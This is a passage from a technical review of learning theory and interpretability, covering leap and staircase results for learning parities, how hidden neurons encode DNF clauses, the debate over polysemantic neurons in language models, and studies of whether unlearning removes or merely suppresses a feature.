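In the staircase, if all three weights start at zero, w1 grows at first like t, w2 like t²/2 and w3 like t⁴/8. Growth in each weight lets the next one start growing. For x1x2x3 alone, each weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so weights that start at zero never move. In practice they start at around 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs that is 0.01, and the weights take about 100 units of time to become large, compared with about one unit for w1 in the staircase. The signal is also weaker, so the steps must be smaller to keep sampling noise from overwhelming it. The time grows as n^(1/2) and the step size has to shrink as n^(-3/2), so the number of steps grows as n².

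### What is proved and what is conjectured

The 2022 theorem covers two-layer networks trained on uniform inputs of +1 and -1, with a fixed number of relevant bits and fresh examples at every step. It applies in the mean-field regime, where the network is wide enough, and the steps small enough or the batches large enough, that training follows a predictable path. Abbe and colleagues prove that such a network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has the merged-staircase property, and that almost every function with the property can be learned this way. A method that only reweights a fixed list of features needs about n³ examples to learn either the three-bit staircase or the three-bit parity.

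"Almost every" here means that, for a given set of Fourier terms, the exceptions are a measure-zero set of coefficients. The paper gives some symmetric examples of these exceptions. But only finitely many choices of coefficients give a Boolean (two-valued) function, and a finite set also has measure zero. The general theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any particular Boolean function, though a leap of 1 is still a strong reason to expect fast learning.

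The 2023 paper also covers functions with leaps greater than 1. Its main claim is the conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network trained on fresh examples with squared error needs about n^(L-1) steps to learn a function of leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. The conjecture again assumes a fixed number of relevant bits and allows for exceptional coefficients.

| Claim | Inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|
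| About n examples are enough only for leap 1, and for almost every function of leap 1 | +1 and -1 | Proved for two-layer networks in the mean-field regime |
| About n^(L-1) steps are enough for certain nested sums | Gaussian | Proved for two-layer networks with modified SGD |
| Learning from noisy correlations takes at least about n^L work | +1 and -1 | Proved |
| Ordinary SGD needs about n^(L-1) steps, or n if L = 1 | Both | Conjectured |

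The nested sums in the second row are functions like x1x2 + x1x2x3x4, where each term contains the previous one and adds at least two variables. The modified SGD trains the hidden layer first and the output weights afterwards, and it limits how large the hidden weights grow. Abbe and colleagues needed both changes for the proof but not in their experiments. The proof does not cover inputs of +1 and -1, although the special networks of Kou, Gu and colleagues match the conjectured n^(k-1) for pure parities on such inputs.

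If the conjecture is right, adding a term can make a target much easier to learn. The six-bit parity x1x2x3x4x5x6 has leap 6, so with 100 inputs it would take about 10^10 steps, ignoring constants. Adding the term x1x2x3 lowers the leap to 3 and the time to about 10,000 steps. A full six-step staircase would take about 100 steps.

### Plateaus between arrivals

The same theory predicts that the loss falls in steps, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, while the weights on the next group of relevant bits slowly grow. When those weights are large enough, the network quickly fits the terms that use those bits, the loss drops, and the network approaches the next saddle point.

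Here is a Boolean example. Let f return x1 when x4 is +1 and x1x2x3 when x4 is -1, which gives

f = (x1 + x1x4 + x1x2x3 - x1x2x3x4)/2.

The terms x1 and x1x4 each add one new bit, and x1x2x3 then adds two. For a network that has found only x1 and x4, the best possible output is (x1 + x1x4)/2. This output is correct whenever x4 is +1 and no better than chance otherwise, so the network's accuracy is 75% and its average squared error is half its starting value. The theory predicts a plateau here until the network learns x2 and x3 together. Someone who saw only the score could easily conclude that the network had finished learning.

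Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden neurons on 100 input bits. The target was the sum of x1 and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The network learnt the terms in that order, in roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. Five-layer networks also learnt in stages when the target was x1 plus the parities of the first three and first six bits, and the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400. On a three-bit staircase among 50 inputs, a two-layer network found all the relevant bits in under 5,000 steps without a plateau.

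The proof establishes the sequence of separate plateaus only when the leaps increase during training, and it requires changing the step size to give the shorter plateaus the right length. In the experiments, a constant step size was enough.

Much of a plateau may also contain little to detect. For a single product of Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that no weight moves far relative to its starting size during an early part of the search. If training of a narrow network stops there, no choice of output weights lets it fit the target. The hidden progress that Barak, Edelman and colleagues measured in parity networks would then occur mostly in the later part of the plateau.

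### Learners that use more than correlations

The leap applies to learners that use the label only through its correlations. With squared error, the gradient is the network's error (its output minus y) times the derivative of its output, so the label enters only through averages of y times some function of x. Theorists call these averages correlational queries. General statistical queries also allow other averages, such as the average of y² times x1.

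This makes no difference if the label is always +1 or -1 and the learner knows how the inputs are distributed. Any function q(x, y) is then equal to

(q(x, 1) + q(x, -1))/2 + y · (q(x, 1) - q(x, -1))/2.

The first part does not involve the label, and the average of the second is a correlation. So changing the loss function cannot help a learner that relies on averages get around the leap of a Boolean function.

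When a target takes more than two values, its square can also help the learner. For example, y = x1x2x3 + x1x2x4 has leap 3, but its square is 2 + 2x3x4. A learner that can use y² finds x3 and x4 first and then x1 and x2, so it never has to find more than two bits at once. Absolute error can supply information about y², because its gradient depends on whether the label is above or below the network's output. The labels here are -2, 0 and 2, so if the network outputs 1, the gradient depends on whether y is 2, which is a function of both y and y².

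Reusing examples has a similar effect even with squared error. A step on an example adds a multiple of y times x to a neuron's weights. When the same example is used again, the neuron's output on it has shifted by an amount that depends on y, so the new gradient depends nonlinearly on y.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study the extreme case, in which a two-layer network uses the whole dataset at every step. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of inputs. They call a direction in the input hard if it has zero correlation with every function of the label and the other relevant directions. The remaining directions are easy, and under certain conditions the network begins to find them within a constant number of steps. A direction can be easy in this sense even when the target has a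 high leap. For example, the cubic target y = z³ - 3z has leap 3, and y has no correlation with z. When Abbe and colleagues trained on this target with fresh examples, the loss stayed on a plateau. But y³ does correlate with z, so the direction is easy for a network that reuses its data.

Hard directions still come later. Montanari and Wang prove that after any constant number of steps the network has learnt almost nothing about them. If there are enough examples, the loss surface then starts to curve downwards in a direction related to the hard ones. They prove that this curvature appears, but have only a heuristic argument and simulations to show that training then follows it. For the target y = z² and a single neuron, they predict that this takes about six examples per input variable, and their simulations match the prediction. Above that threshold the neuron can show grokking.

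For a parity with labels of +1 and -1, applying a function to the label doesn't help, but reusing examples may still reduce the number needed. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^(L/2) examples are enough when the leap L is 2 or more, compared with n^(L-1) when each example is used only once. For a six-bit parity, where L = 6, that would be n³ instead of n⁵.

### What the order of learning implies for edits

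None of these experiments edits a trained network, so the consequences for safety edits are inferences. Suppose a network has learnt the function above that returns x1 or x1x2x3, and someone sets every hidden weight on x1 to zero. All four Fourier terms contain x1, and flipping x1 always flips the answer, so the edited network does no better than chance on any part of the task. Removing an early feature can therefore destroy everything learnt on top of it. If the edit removes x2 and x3 instead, the network can still answer correctly when x4 is +1. It also keeps x1 and x4, two of the four variables it needs to compute the part it lost.

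Those remaining parts could make relearning fast. By the conjectured formula, learning a six-bit parity among 100 inputs takes about 10^10 steps from scratch, but only about 10^4 if the network still has three of the six bits. After an edit that cleanly removes a late feature, the network would therefore relearn that feature much faster than a network that had never learnt the early bits. However, the formula is for training from small random weights, and nobody has proved it for an edited network.

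The order of learning also does not determine how the finished network computes its answer. In a two-layer network every hidden neuron receives the inputs directly, so a neuron for a late term does not use the output of a neuron for an early one. Deleting the early neuron damages the late term only if the same neuron helps compute both. This is the case in the network that Abbe and colleagues analyse, where neurons with suitable starting signs first acquire large weights on the early bits and then on the late ones as well. Another network might use separate neurons for the two terms, so that deleting the early ones leaves the late term intact. The leap is a property of the target function, so it is the same for both networks and cannot predict whether removing the early term would also damage the late one.

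## What do hidden neurons encode when the target is a DNF?

Predicting what an edit will damage requires knowing how a trained network's computation is divided among its neurons. DNFs are a good target for studying this because each clause could naturally have its own neuron. One group of researchers found hidden neurons that each matched a single clause. Another found clauses spread over several neurons, and neurons that contributed to several clauses. Deleting a neuron that contributes to only one clause affects only that clause, while deleting a shared neuron weakens several clauses and may not fully remove any of them.

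### How hard are DNFs to learn?

A DNF with a fixed number of clauses, k, is easy to learn from examples, however the inputs are distributed. Multiplying out the clauses turns the DNF into an AND of ORs, each with at most one input (or negated input) from each clause. With n inputs, there are only about (2n)^k such ORs, so a learner can list them all and strike out every OR that is false on some example labeled true.

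This method becomes too slow when the number of clauses grows with n. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, prove that however slowly that number grows, no polynomial-time learner can get the error down to 10% for every DNF and every input distribution. This holds even if the learner may output any rule, not only a DNF. They assume that certain pseudorandom generators exist. These turn a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a random string, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The result also covers two-layer networks, because they construct a small network that computes the DNF with one hidden neuron for each clause. If the assumption holds, no efficient method can always find this network or an equivalent.

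Uniform inputs make the problem easier, but DNFs with many clauses can still be hard for gradient methods because they include parities, such as the ten-bit parity with its 512 clauses. Typical DNFs are much easier. *Learning random monotone DNF* (Jackson, Lee et al., 2007) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns most randomly chosen DNFs without negations from uniform examples. Efficient algorithms also exist for uniform inputs when the DNF is read-once, meaning that each variable appears in at most one clause, as in (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x3 AND x4). Networks can learn small read-once DNFs, so researchers can then examine what the hidden neurons do.

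### Neurons that match single clauses

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained convex networks on uniform inputs. A network is convex if its output is a convex function of its inputs, and a two-layer ReLU network is convex if none of its output weights is negative. Gradient methods found compact solutions whose neurons were aligned with the clauses of the DNF. Many networks without this alignment would also have fitted the training data perfectly, so the training process must favour aligned neurons.

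To explain this, Bronstein and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When a network already classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can still lower a loss such as the logistic loss. The weights then grow without limit, and only their direction settles. For a large class of ReLU networks, the final direction has to meet the first-order conditions for finding the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1. Weights that meet these conditions are called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point. The smallest weights form a KKT point, but there may be others.

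Bronstein and colleagues prove that, in their setting, networks that fit the data by memorising training points are not KKT points, so gradient flow cannot converge to them. They also prove that the globally optimal KKT points, those with the smallest weights, correspond exactly to the networks aligned with the clauses. The theorems don't rule out gradient flow converging to a KKT point that is neither a memorising solution nor globally optimal, so the evidence that training reaches the aligned networks is experimental.

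### Clauses spread over several neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs (numbered from 0, each with value 0 or 1), 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The target was an OR of eight two-variable ANDs, such as x3 AND x11, with each variable in exactly one clause. They used 30,000 random assignments with two to six true variables each, balanced so that about half satisfied the formula.

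The raw table of first-layer weights looked like noise. Adler and colleagues then put the two columns for each clause next to each other and kept only the neurons with positive output weights. In each of these neurons, the two variables of a clause had almost the same weight. The neurons where both weights are positive form the clause's feature code. These are three of the codes:

| Clause | Neurons in its code |
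|---|---|
| x3 AND x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x9 AND x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x5 AND x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Each neuron in a code computes roughly ReLU(xi + xj - b) for the clause's two variables. To compute AND exactly, b would be 1, so that one true variable gives 0 and two give 1. In ten networks trained on ANDs of this kind, the average bias was -0.61, so b was 0.61. In ten networks trained on a plain OR of all the inputs, where one true variable is enough, the average bias was close to zero.

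The codes overlap, so neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 4 responds to four clauses, including x3 AND x11 and x0 AND x4, so it also responds when x3 and x4 are both true, although no clause contains that pair. The other neurons in the code reduce this error. Suppose every weight is +1 inside a code and -1 outside it, all output weights are 1, and b is 0.6. If x3 and x11 are true, six neurons output 1.4 each, for a total of 8.4. If x3 and x4 are true, the total is only 2.8, because only neurons 0 and 4 respond. The two weights cancel in the other neurons of x3's code.

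But 2.8 is still too much, because the output neuron has no bias and any positive total counts as true. Neurons with negative output weights have to bring the total below zero. Adler and colleagues call these neurons negative witnesses and those with positive output weights positive witnesses. Neuron 3 is a negative witness with positive weights on both x3 and x4, so it responds strongly to this false pair. Its weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when both variables are true.

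The negative witnesses therefore detect a true variable whose partner is false, a pattern that Adler and colleagues compare to an XOR. A single ReLU neuron can detect only one half of an XOR. For example, ReLU(x3 - x11) responds when x3 is true and x11 is false, and detecting the reverse case takes another neuron with the signs swapped. Every false training input had at least two true variables, all with false partners, so the pattern was present in every such input.

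Longer clauses work similarly. For a clause of four variables, a negative witness can have weights -1, -1, -1 and +2 and a bias of +1. If all four variables are true, the total is 0 and the neuron is inactive. If only one of the first three is false, the total is 1 and the neuron activates, which counts against the clause. If only the fourth is false, the total is -2, so another neuron has to detect that case. When a clause contains a negated variable, the neurons in its code have a negative weight on that variable. In a network with 16 neurons and only two such clauses, the codes still shared two neurons.

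### Reading the formula from the weights

Adler and colleagues could recover a whole formula of two-variable clauses from the first-layer weights, without running the network. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each variable's column with the column it correlated with most. Absolute values make the negative witnesses useful too, because the two variables in a clause have weights of opposite sign there. In tests on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and dataset size, the method was almost always right when the network had enough training data to make few errors on new inputs.

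This is a strong result for a simple method, but the method relies on knowing that the formula consists of separate pairs. Without that knowledge, a reader of the weights can infer a different formula from the one the experimenters chose. Adler and colleagues trained the same kind of network on an AND of eight two-variable ORs and expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs. Most of the neurons instead detected pairs of false variables and had negative output weights, so the network had learnt "no pair is entirely false", which is logically equivalent to the target formula.

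Another experiment tested how much of the network's computation the positive codes account for. The network had to decide whether a 128-bit string contained four 1s in a row. In every string, all the 1s lay within a stretch of eight bits. Each run of four had a code of about 13 neurons on average, and a pair of codes shared about two neurons. Adler and colleagues wrote a decoder that used only the activations of the positive witnesses. It gave wrong yes-or-no answers on about 7% of inputs, compared with about 1% for the network. It also listed exactly where the runs were on 83% of inputs, although the network was trained only to answer yes or no.

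As with parities, part of the mechanism forms before the network answers correctly. In a network with 32 neurons and four clauses of four variables, the positive codes grew quickly during the first pass through the data and stopped growing after the second, when the error was still about 55%. The error disappeared only after the negative witnesses had changed from an early pattern, with two positive and two negative weights per clause, to the pattern with three negative weights.

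### When the codes no longer fit

In other experiments, Adler and colleagues varied the number of four-variable clauses from 2 to 64, with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. The networks began to make errors on the training data when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons. At that point, each clause had on average fewer than two neurons with positive weights on all four of its variables.

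A short calculation explains the threshold. About half of the j hidden neurons are positive witnesses, and in each of them about half of the weights on the ℓ inputs are positive. That makes jℓ/4 positive weights. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so k clauses can have about

jℓ/(16k)

neurons each, if overlaps are ignored. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses this is 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly that number.

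The formula also shows that the match between clauses and neurons depends on the number of inputs. Setting the formula equal to 2 gives k = jℓ/32, which equals j only because all of these networks had 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, the same reasoning would put the threshold at two clauses per neuron. But the formula can't hold for very large k. In a network with 32 neurons, it falls to 1 at 64 clauses and keeps falling, whereas random signs alone would give each clause about one neuron with four positive weights, however many clauses there were.

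Adler and colleagues conclude that the network has no other method to use once the codes no longer fit. Their evidence is that errors and missing codes appear together in networks of all three sizes. This doesn't establish that the missing codes cause the errors, but Adler and colleagues had predicted the connection from the way the codes work.

### Why do the two results differ?

The eight-clause formula is a read-once DNF, so the type of target cannot explain the difference. Several other conditions differ:

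| | Bronstein and colleagues | Adler and colleagues, eight-clause network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform | Two to six of 16 variables true |
| Output weights | Convex network | Positive or negative |
| Training | Gradient methods | Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight |
| Neurons found | Aligned with single clauses | Shared among clauses |

The network with shared neurons was large enough for a simpler solution. Eight neurons could each have detected one clause, and a ninth with a constant output and a negative output weight could have replaced the missing output bias. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find overlapping codes because there are so many more of them. There are about 5 × 10^8 ways to assign eight clauses to separate neurons out of 16, but about 10^29 ways to give each clause a code of five neurons,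 though many of those codes would overlap too much to work.

Adler and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the convex networks are evidence against it. In that case too, many networks without aligned neurons would have fitted the training data, but gradient methods still found the aligned ones. To tell whether the hypothesis is right, we need to know which solutions training tends to reach as well as how many there are.

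Lecomte and colleagues' work on incidental polysemanticity, described earlier, suggests another explanation, which is that two features can share a neuron because the random starting weights happen to favour it for both. If each of the eight clauses were assigned to one of 16 neurons at random, we would expect 1.75 of the 28 pairs of clauses to share a neuron. In the network that Adler and colleagues examined, four clauses use neuron 4, which alone makes six pairs. Random starting weights may explain which clauses share a neuron, but they don't explain why each clause uses so many neurons.

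The architecture probably matters more. A convex network can't have negative witnesses, so it can't cancel a false signal like the one from x3 and x4. It can only raise the threshold for calling an input true, which works less well as false signals add up. Aligned neurons don't produce these false signals. This is an inference from how the two kinds of network work, since neither study compares them directly.

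Architecture has a more extreme effect in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), which studies networks wired as a tree in the same shape as the target circuit, so that each small unit receives only two bits. The paper proves that each unit learns the corresponding gate if the output of every gate in the target correlates with the label and some further conditions hold. Overlapping codes can't form in these networks because no unit receives the inputs of two unrelated gates.

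Training on uniform inputs might push even an unrestricted network towards a nearly convex one. On uniform inputs, the eight-clause formula would be true about 90% of the time, since the chance that all eight pairs fail is (3/4)^8, or about 10%. Adler and colleagues mention that when 90% of the training examples were true, very few neurons had negative output weights. The parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, which were trained on uniform inputs, would be consistent with this if their few surviving neurons do compute a DNF.

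The effect of the starting weights' scale is harder to assess. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) studies networks whose output is multiplied by c² when every weight is multiplied by c. This includes two-layer ReLU networks without an output bias. If the starting weights are small enough, then while they are still tiny they turn towards directions that are KKT points of a function measuring how well the network's output correlates with the labels. Small starting weights could therefore lead many neurons to a few shared directions, whereas neurons with large starting weights might keep more of their random differences.

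However, those few directions need not be single clauses. For (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) on uniform inputs of +1 and -1, a neuron with no bias and a weight vector of length 1 has an average product with the label of 0.354 if it has equal weights on x1 and x2 and zero weight elsewhere, and 0.375 if it has equal weights on all four variables. Adding a little weight on x3 and x4 to the first neuron also raises this average, so a neuron aligned with one clause would drift away from it. In this example, small starting weights favour a neuron that mixes the clauses. Neurons aligned with single clauses would have to form later, which is possible. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) shows that when training passes close to certain later saddle points, the weights that are still small again settle into particular directions.

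Two studies of networks' bias toward certain functions don't resolve the question. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the scale of random weights barely changes which Boolean functions a ReLU network tends to express. But here both arrangements of neurons compute the same function, so a bias toward certain functions can't distinguish between them. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, trace step by step how interpretable features emerge, but they use a Monte Carlo learning algorithm, which searches by random sampling. Their result shows that a learner can form readable features on Boolean data, but not which features gradient descent tends to produce.

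The convex architecture and the balance of true and false examples are the best-supported explanations so far. A direct test would be to train the eight-clause network again on uniform inputs, and then again with no negative output weights allowed. If the codes still overlapped in both cases, something else would have to explain the overlap, perhaps the optimiser, because the theorems about gradient flow don't cover Adam.

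### The same dispute about language models

Researchers disagree in a similar way about neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of language models, the parts of a transformer that most resemble the networks above. In 2023, Anthropic argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features.

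*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that became the standard example of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons and read it out again later, but Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads out that combination. An early image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to its architecture, but not to its size or training data, the whole model became readable.

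Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

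Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternative was random text. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

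In a blog post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each is easy to describe. The post also reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons. However, inneratom-ai did not run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

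The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the output. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

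The DNF network shows why this figure is compatible with shared neurons. Neuron 4 responds to four clauses, but its only effect is to make the answer "true" more likely. A language model's neuron can add something much richer than a single number. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Part 2* of their study that it adds its activation times a fixed vector. That vector is the same whatever made the neuron fire, so later layers need information from other neurons to tell the possible causes apart.

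Shone and Dunlap also find that a model usually keeps answering correctly about a fact until they have changed a large number of its neurons. Most of these neurons stand for related concepts, so one can still interpret how the model recalls the fact. But an editor has to find enough of them and change them without disturbing what else they do. In the eight-clause network, deleting all six neurons in the code for x3 AND x11 would also remove two of the four neurons for x9 AND x13, and three of the five for x5 AND x12.

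Other researchers at Anthropic still treat neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) present this view as background to their study of weights, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and not as a new measurement against the work on neurons.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position, expecting overlapping directions in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its results) but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and another is that the residual stream needs compression more. The argument concerns networks close to full capacity, so it doesn't rule out codes like those in the eight-clause network, which overlapped even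 though the network had enough neurons to give each clause its own.

In reply to the Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that how readable a network looks depends on the inputs researchers use to study it. Researchers study interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which ordinary text may rarely contain. A neuron with one clear role on a sample of ordinary text could have another on prompts outside that sample, and a description based on the sample would miss the second role.

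## When a small network stops giving an answer, is the feature gone?

A network that no longer recognises a clause may have lost the clause's feature code, the set of hidden neurons that together compute it. Or the network may still have the code but no longer act on it. The first case is removal and the second is suppression, which is usually easier to undo. Two studies from 2026 try to distinguish these cases in networks small enough for researchers to check the weights.

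### Four ways to silence a clause

Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1, and four hidden neurons compute the clause x1 AND x2. Each of them outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), which is 1 when both variables are true and 0 otherwise. The output neuron gives each of these values a weight of 1, adds them up, and answers "true" if the total is above 2. When both variables are true, the total is 4. Any of these edits would silence the clause:

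| Edit | Change | Output of each of the four neurons when x1 = x2 = 1 | Total | Code still in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller output weights | From 1 to 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| More negative bias | From -1 to -2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Added negative evidence | A fifth neuron, also ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), with output weight -3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Erased code | All eight weights on x1 and x2 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

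Only the last edit removes the code. With smaller output weights or added negative evidence, the four neurons still fire together whenever x1 and x2 are both true, so the clause is visible in their activations. With a more negative bias, they never fire and the clause is no longer visible there, but their matching weights on x1 and x2 still identify the pair. Adler and colleagues recovered whole formulas from weights of this kind.

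Someone who can edit the weights can undo the bias change by resetting one number per neuron. Gradient descent can't do this, because a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every input has a gradient of zero. In this example, fine-tuning would have to build the clause from other neurons, even though the old code is still there. Neurons in larger networks have weights on many variables and are seldom inactive on every input.

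Erasing a code is also harder when clauses share variables. If two clauses share a neuron but no variables, an editor can set one clause's weights to zero without changing the other's. If they also share a variable, they share some weights, so zeroing all of one clause's weights alters the other clause.

Added negative evidence seems to be common in language models. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of an answer, before and after a three-billion-parameter model unlearned facts about celebrities. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability, which is less direct than reading a code from the weights. The unlearning methods mostly strengthened neurons that lower the answer's probability, and did less to weaken the neurons that raise it. Later fine-tuning brought back many of the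 facts.

### Unlearning one clause of a DNF

Kodama and colleagues trained two-layer networks on DNFs and then made them unlearn one or two clauses. The formulas ranged from four clauses of four variables each to eight clauses of eight variables each. As in the networks of Adler and colleagues, each hidden neuron was either a positive or a negative witness.

They tried three unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, so the loss on the target clause goes up.
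- The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network on the target clause, records how much each weight changes, and subtracts these changes from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause.

Each method was tuned on a four-clause formula until the network recognised no inputs that satisfied only the target clause, while still recognising as many as possible of the inputs that satisfied the other clauses.

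To see whether the code had survived, they compared the weights for the clause before and after the edit by cosine distance. This is 0 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They then fine-tuned the edited networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when the network again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied the target clause. For formulas whose clauses shared no variables, the results were:

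| | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, positive witnesses | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.013 |
| Cosine distance, negative witnesses | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.989 |
| Epochs to recover, target clause only | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Epochs to recover, all clauses | 9 | 10 | No run recovered |
| Epochs to recover, other clauses only | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 14 (17% failed) | No run recovered |

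(The times are medians, apparently over the runs that recovered.)

Gradient ascent and the task vector method left the code almost unchanged. Even the distance of 0.017 corresponds to an angle of only about 11 degrees. So these methods suppressed the clause, but the distances don't show whether they did it through the biases, the output weights or small shifts in the code itself.

The distilled network had never been trained on the target clause, so its training time is a rough estimate of how long the clause takes to learn from scratch. It needed 17 epochs with examples of the target clause alone, and the old code cut that by about half for the other networks. When the fine-tuning data covered all clauses, the distilled network failed to learn the target clause within 60 epochs. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new code for the remaining clauses leaves little room for another clause.

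The failed recoveries are better evidence than the large cosine distance that distillation left the clause out. Two networks with different random starting weights can compute the same clause with different neurons, so a new network that had learnt every clause might also be at a distance of about 1.

The recovery times have a weakness too, because they don't account for false alarms. A network that started answering "true" to nearly everything would count as recovered, and this could easily happen when every fine-tuning example satisfies the target clause. For the other two kinds of data, the distilled networks are a partial control, since they had the same fine-tuning and didn't recover.

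Surprisingly, training on the other clauses could bring back the target clause. When clauses shared variables, it came back faster and more often. For task vectors, the median recovery time fell from 14 epochs to 6, with no failures. For gradient ascent, the rate of failure to recover fell from 54% to 17%. Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. The edit might be so shallow that any small disturbance undoes it, or training on the other clauses might push the weights back toward their values before the edit.

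To decide between these explanations, they split the change in the weights during fine-tuning into a part parallel to the change during unlearning and a part at right angles to it. After task vector unlearning, the parallel part averaged 91–100% of the length of the whole change. After gradient ascent, it averaged 85–100% for the weights of the target clause, and sometimes less for the others. A change in a random direction would average about 42% for clauses of four variables and 29% for clauses of eight, so random drift is a poor explanation. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further in the direction of unlearning, but they probably moved back, since the networks regained the clause.

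### A feature hidden behind a threshold

False alarms are central to the other study. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, which have magnitudes instead of being true or false. Each is absent (0) nine times out of ten and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses them into four hidden dimensions:

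h = Ex, and output = ReLU(Uh + b).

The encoder E gives each feature a direction in the hidden space. The decoder U and the biases b turn the hidden state h back into 16 outputs, one for each feature.

In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues set two features, A and B, by hand to point in exactly opposite directions, which makes them an antipodal pair. They also ran 1,200 trainings in which the network learned its own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently and in 48% when they never occurred together.

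To suppress B, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder and biases to keep reconstructing the input, with a penalty on the square of B's output. They then measured how well the output still separated inputs with B from inputs without it, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without B, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

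After suppression, B's AUROC averaged 0.505 over 100 antipodal networks. Resetting one parameter, B's bias, to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 networks, B's AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the old bias restored. Restoring B's output weights without the bias gave only 0.557, so suppression worked mostly by changing the bias.

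An example with made-up numbers shows why this works. Suppose B's output applies a ReLU to a score, and B adds 0.8 times its magnitude to that score. A points the opposite way, so it subtracts 0.8 times its magnitude. Suppression has lowered the bias from -0.1 to -1.

| Input | Score after suppression | Output after suppression | Output with old bias | Absolute value of the suppressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
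| B alone, magnitude 1 | -0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
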